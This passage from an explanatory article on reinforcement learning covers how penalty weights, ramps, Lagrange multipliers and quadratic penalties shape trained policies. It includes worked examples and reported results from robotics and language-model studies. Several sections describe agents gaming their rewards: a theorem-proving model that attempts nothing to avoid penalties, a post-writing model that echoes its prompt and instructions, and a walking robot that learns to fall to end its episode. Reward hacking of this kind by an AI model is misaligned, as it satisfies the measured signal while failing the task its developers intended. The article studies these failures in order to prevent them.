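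The agent may never learn to work carefully, though. If an untrained agent succeeds 5% of the time and breaks two rules per attempt, it earns 0.05 − 2λ on average. Doing nothing earns 0, which is better for any λ above 0.025, and is very easy to learn. The finished agent needs a penalty at least eight times that threshold.

If every useful action is penalised, doing nothing can be the best policy overall. For example, if walking earns 1 point and uses 4 units of energy, standing still is better for any penalty weight λ above 0.25.

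*RLVP* tested the extreme case, a penalty with no reward for the outcome. A model with 30 billion parameters learned to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose software checks each step of a proof. Its only training signal was a penalty for each step that Lean rejected. Success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs, because the model could avoid errors by attempting nothing. Three other signals that included no penalty kept working in every run. When the researchers combined the penalty with a credit for good steps, two runs collapsed and the third reached a success rate of 100%. Because the results varied so much, the researchers make claims only about which signals kept working.

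The choice of rules matters as well as the strength of the penalty. In a simulated airline's customer service, generic rules such as "confirm before calling" led the agent to stop making the risky calls within a few rounds of training. Rules that helped with the task, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect when the researchers phased them out early, but on average they did no better than rewarding the outcome alone. *RLVP* also advises against penalising unproductive steps, because that too encourages inaction.

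### Small penalties that add up

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe how several modest penalties can overwhelm a reward. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. The reward, typically between 0.1 and 0.8, measured how closely a post resembled earlier posts that had done well.

After about 100 steps, the model responded to each prompt with the article's title followed by a link in all eight attempts. Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for answers that resembled one another, and the model began to repeat phrases within a single post. They then penalised repetition too. Other penalties, of 0.2 to 0.3 points each, applied to copying the prompt, suspicious patterns and empty answers. The model started to echo its prompt and eventually its standing instructions, which incurred a penalty, though an original post could incur several at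 once.

The developers cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and now recommend keeping the largest possible total below half the typical reward. Their account is anecdotal because they also reworded the instructions and ran no controlled comparison. They also give conflicting figures, citing 0.85 both as the total that caused the problem and as the total after the cut. The account is still a useful warning that small penalties add up. Five penalties of 0.2 total 1.0, which is twice a reward of 0.5.

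### Ending the episode to escape the penalty

An agent that loses points at every step can also gain by finishing early. Suppose a clumsy walking robot earns 0.1 points per step for progress and loses 0.3 to penalties on torque and jerk. An episode lasts 100 steps unless the robot falls. Staying upright earns

100 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −20 points,

while falling after 5 steps earns −1. Training therefore rewards the robot for falling over.

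A penalty of more than 19 points for falling would fix this, as would a bonus for each step the robot survives. With a bonus of 0.3, staying upright earns 10 points and falling after 5 steps earns 0.5. The same bonus would make no difference if every episode lasted 100 steps, because it would raise every policy's score equally. A survival bonus that is too large can teach a robot to stand still, as sometimes happened with Massiani and colleagues' hopping robot.

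*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* describes a related problem with constraints that cut off future reward. A simulated four-legged robot with an arm had to move its gripper to a target on lunar terrain. Whenever the robot exceeded a limit, training multiplied the reward for that step by 1 − δ and treated the episode as over with probability δ. For soft limits such as speed, δ grew with the size of the violation, up to 0.25, and it was 1 for hard limits such as not falling over.

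If the reward includes an ordinary penalty on power, the robot receives

(1 − δ)(r − λψ),

where r is the task reward and ψ is the power it uses. Suppose r is 1 and λψ is 1.4. The robot loses 0.4 points per step while it stays within its limits. If it breaks a soft limit and δ is 0.25, it loses only 0.3, and it has a 25% chance of escaping all later losses. The paper argues more broadly that any violation makes the penalised behaviour cheaper. But the same factor also shrinks the task reward, so a violation pays in itself only when the reward it cuts off is negative.

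The paper addresses this by making every term of the reward positive and bounded. The robot receives w × exp(−ψ/μ) instead of −λψ, where w is the largest reward available for saving power and μ sets how quickly the reward declines as ψ rises. Multiplying a positive reward by 1 − δ can only reduce it, so the robot can no longer escape a penalty by breaking a limit.

This kind of reward gives the robot little reason to avoid the most extreme effort, apart from its separate limits on torque and joint speed. With μ = 100 watts, raising power from 50 to 100 watts reduces the reward from 0.61w to 0.37w, but going from 300 to 400 watts reduces it only from 0.05w to 0.02w. The paper does not compare the robot with a version trained with ordinary penalties, so its case for positive rewards rests on argument alone.

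### Sweeps and ramps

The simplest way to choose λ is a sweep, in which developers train a policy with each of several values and keep the best. Each value requires a full training run. Developers also need a measure other than the penalised reward to decide which policy is best, because lowering λ raises the penalised reward of any policy that incurs a penalty. Choosing λ by the results of the final test runs can make those results look better than they should, as it did for the *POISE* penalty on Hopper.

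A ramp raises λ during training, so the policy can first learn the task under a weak penalty. The lunar robot's developers raised the maximum δ for soft limits from 0.05 to 0.25 over the first 60% of training, to stop the policy from becoming too cautious early on.

Ahn and colleagues tested how much it helps to increase a penalty gradually. Their smoothness penalty, CATS, rises linearly from zero to λ over the course of training. They compared it with fixed penalties of λ/2, which matches its average strength, and λ, which matches its final strength. Each cell lists the return, then a measure of roughness, where lower is smoother.

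| Task | No penalty | Fixed at λ/2 | Fixed at λ | Ramp from 0 to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1,411 / 1.46 | 3,024 / 0.16 | 2,973 / 0.12 | 2,973 / 0.13 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 / 1.16 | 2,784 / 0.27 | 2,664 / 0.21 | 3,002 / 0.22 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 / 1.68 | 3,777 / 0.46 | 3,188 / 0.34 | 4,071 / 0.41 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,656 / 2.29 | 3,129 / 0.53 | 2,572 / 0.29 | 4,251 / 0.56 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 / 1.51 | 2,807 / 0.31 | 2,893 / 0.26 | 3,046 / 0.26 |
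| Walker, SAC | 4,189 / 1.27 | 4,465 / 0.43 | 4,362 / 0.40 | 4,714 / 0.42 |

The ramp had the highest return in five of the six settings. It also gave smoother movement than the fixed penalty of λ/2 in five settings. Many of the differences in return are small compared with the variation between the ten training runs. The difference is clearest for Ant with SAC, where both fixed penalties reduced the return and the ramp did not. Ahn and colleagues suggest that late penalties also have more influence on the final policy, because later updates can undo the effect of early ones.

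By contrast, *RLVP* phases out its step scores. On a set of file-handling tasks, agents that kept receiving the scores drifted towards long, over-compliant episodes. Phasing out a penalty is riskier if breaking the rule still helps the agent succeed, since the outcome reward may then teach it to break the rule again.

### A limit with a moving multiplier

Developers can also choose a limit and let training find λ. They ask for the highest average reward J_R(π) for which the average cost J_c(π) does not exceed a limit b. The usual method is named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It maximises

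J_R(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b)

over policies, and adjusts λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, after each update:

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − b)).

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

As an invented example, let the limit be 60 joules of energy per walk and η be 0.01. The multiplier starts at zero.

| Update | Energy used | Amount over the limit | Change in λ | New λ |
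|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 J | 40 J | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 80 J | 20 J | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 50 J | −10 J | −0.10 | 0.50 |

If energy use settles at 60 joules, λ stops changing. If the robot would use less than 60 joules anyway, λ falls to zero and the penalty disappears.

The multiplier λ reflects past violations as well as the current one, so it can overshoot. After the third update, the robot is already below its limit, but λ is still higher than it was after the first. The policy may then use less energy than the limit allows until λ has fallen, and afterwards exceed the limit again.

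Sometimes no value of λ makes the policy meet the limit exactly. Suppose a robot has a fast gait that earns 10 points and uses 100 joules, and a slow gait that earns 4 points and uses 40. The fast gait has the higher penalised reward when λ is below 0.1, and the slow gait does when λ is above 0.1. The best policy within a limit of 60 joules uses the fast gait a third of the time, but during training the policy may instead keep switching between the two gaits as λ moves around 0.1. Average energy use over the whole of training could then be 60 joules, even though the final policy uses 40 or 100.

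### Quadratic and exact penalties

A fixed penalty that applies only above the limit avoids the moving multiplier. Suppose a policy earns 2x points for behaviour of size x, and the limit is x = 1. A quadratic penalty subtracts λ(x − 1)² above the limit, so the best choice is where 2 = 2λ(x − 1), or

x = 1 + 1/λ.

The policy goes to 2 with λ = 1, to 1.1 with λ = 10, and to 1.01 with λ = 100. It always exceeds the limit at least slightly, because a quadratic penalty is almost flat just above the limit.

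An exact penalty subtracts λ(x − 1) when x is above the limit of 1, like the threshold penalty in the example of effort and wear. Each extra unit of x brings a reward of 2, so the best choice of x is exactly 1 for any λ above 2. If λ is below 2, the policy makes x as large as it can.

The drawback of an exact penalty is its sharp corner. With λ = 10, the slope of the penalised reward changes from +2 just below the limit to −8 just above it, so a training algorithm that takes fixed-size steps tends to jump back and forth across the limit. A quadratic penalty has no corner, but it becomes steep quickly when λ is large, so training has to take smaller steps.

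In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) calculate how much more training a stronger penalty requires for agents that explore without outside reward. These agents try to visit states and actions as evenly as possible while respecting a limit. To guarantee a violation of at most ε with a quadratic penalty, the coefficient must grow in proportion to 1/ε, and the number of practice attempts grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. Halving the permitted violation therefore doubles the coefficient and multiplies the attempts by about 64. Wolf and colleagues think this estimate is pessimistic. In their grid world, raising the coefficient from 1 to 100 only doubled the training time, from about 5,000 rounds to 10,000.

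They also compared their quadratic penalty with an earlier method that uses a multiplier. The table shows how often policies from late in training stayed below the limit or within 0.01 of it.

| Task | Quadratic penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 94.5% | 53.3% |

Even after the researchers tuned the multiplier method, its policies kept oscillating around the limit. On the cart task, they kept the pole up for more than 60 steps only 42% of the time, compared with 86% for the quadratic penalty. These results favour a fixed quadratic penalty when developers can tolerate a small violation, though neither task had an ordinary reward to balance against the penalty.

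### An energy limit for a walking robot

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a limit with a weighted penalty on a more practical problem. They trained BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall, to walk at 0.1 metres per second. In the standard version, they included a penalty on motor power in the reward and tried nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights hardly reduced energy use, high ones made the robot fall often, and none of the nine gave a satisfactory balance.

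In the constrained version, a multiplier limited energy to 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts, and a second multiplier kept the gait symmetrical. Energy use settled near the limit, and the robot stayed upright for almost the full episode. It did so with multiplier step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so this setting needed little tuning. (The paper prints the update with a minus sign in front of the excess cost, which would weaken the penalty during a violation. This is presumably a misprint, because the text describes the multiplier rising.)

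The researchers then tested the policies on the real robot in ten runs of ten seconds each. All three walked at about 0.12 metres per second.

| Controller | Motor power |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the robot | 9.1 W |
| Reinforcement learning with a weighted energy penalty | 3.9 W |
| Reinforcement learning with an energy limit | 1.7 W |

In simulation, the policy with the energy limit withstood pushes about as well as the one with the weighted penalty, so using less energy did not make it noticeably easier to knock over.

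It is less clear why the limit worked better. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should favour much the same policy. The nine weights may have missed that value, or the multiplier may have helped by starting at zero and rising as the robot learned, as a ramp does. Huang and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty on energy above the limit only, with a coefficient of 1. It also met both limits, although training took longer. This suggests that much of the benefit came from setting a limit, and less from adjusting the multiplier.

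Adding more limits made training harder. When the researchers also constrained foot clearance, foot speed on contact and collisions between the robot's limbs, the robot fell much sooner, and no method met the collision limit. They kept only the limits on energy and symmetry.

### Where the limit comes from

Huang and colleagues chose the 60-joule limit by searching. The policy trained with a weighted penalty used about 100 joules, so they tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules, and judged that 60 gave the best balance between saving energy and staying upright. They still had to run a sweep, but over limits instead of weights. Joules are easier to reason about than weights, and the researchers could see directly whether the robot fell.

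Developers of language models often lack such a direct check. In the earlier example of answer length, the true value peaked at 300 words. A limit of 600 words would give a true value of 0, yet a multiplier would enforce it just as well as a limit of 300. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula for λ also depends on the true reward, so it has the same problem.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which was early in using multipliers to train language models on human preferences. They combined several reward models, each a useful guide only up to a certain score, and used multipliers to keep the policy from pushing any score past that point. Finding those points required a separate evaluation measure to stand in for the true reward.

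Limits can also conflict with the task. The lunar robot had a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second and ten seconds to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away, so it had to move at the limit the whole way to reach the farthest ones in time. It exceeded the limit 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% when trained without the limit. A stricter penalty would have made the robot give up on the farthest targets, and only the designers can judge whether that would have been better.

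The right limit may differ between scenarios too. BRUCE needed 80 joules to walk at 0.2 metres per second, and Huang and colleagues expect stairs would require a looser limit, because the robot has to lift its feet higher. A limit on the average also permits rare extremes. For example, nine walks at 50 joules and one at 150 would meet an average limit of 60. If a single extreme action could break the robot, designers need a limit on each action, like the lunar robot's hard limits on falls, impacts and collisions. After training, the lunar robot violated none of these limits in 5,000 simulated episodes on easy terrain.
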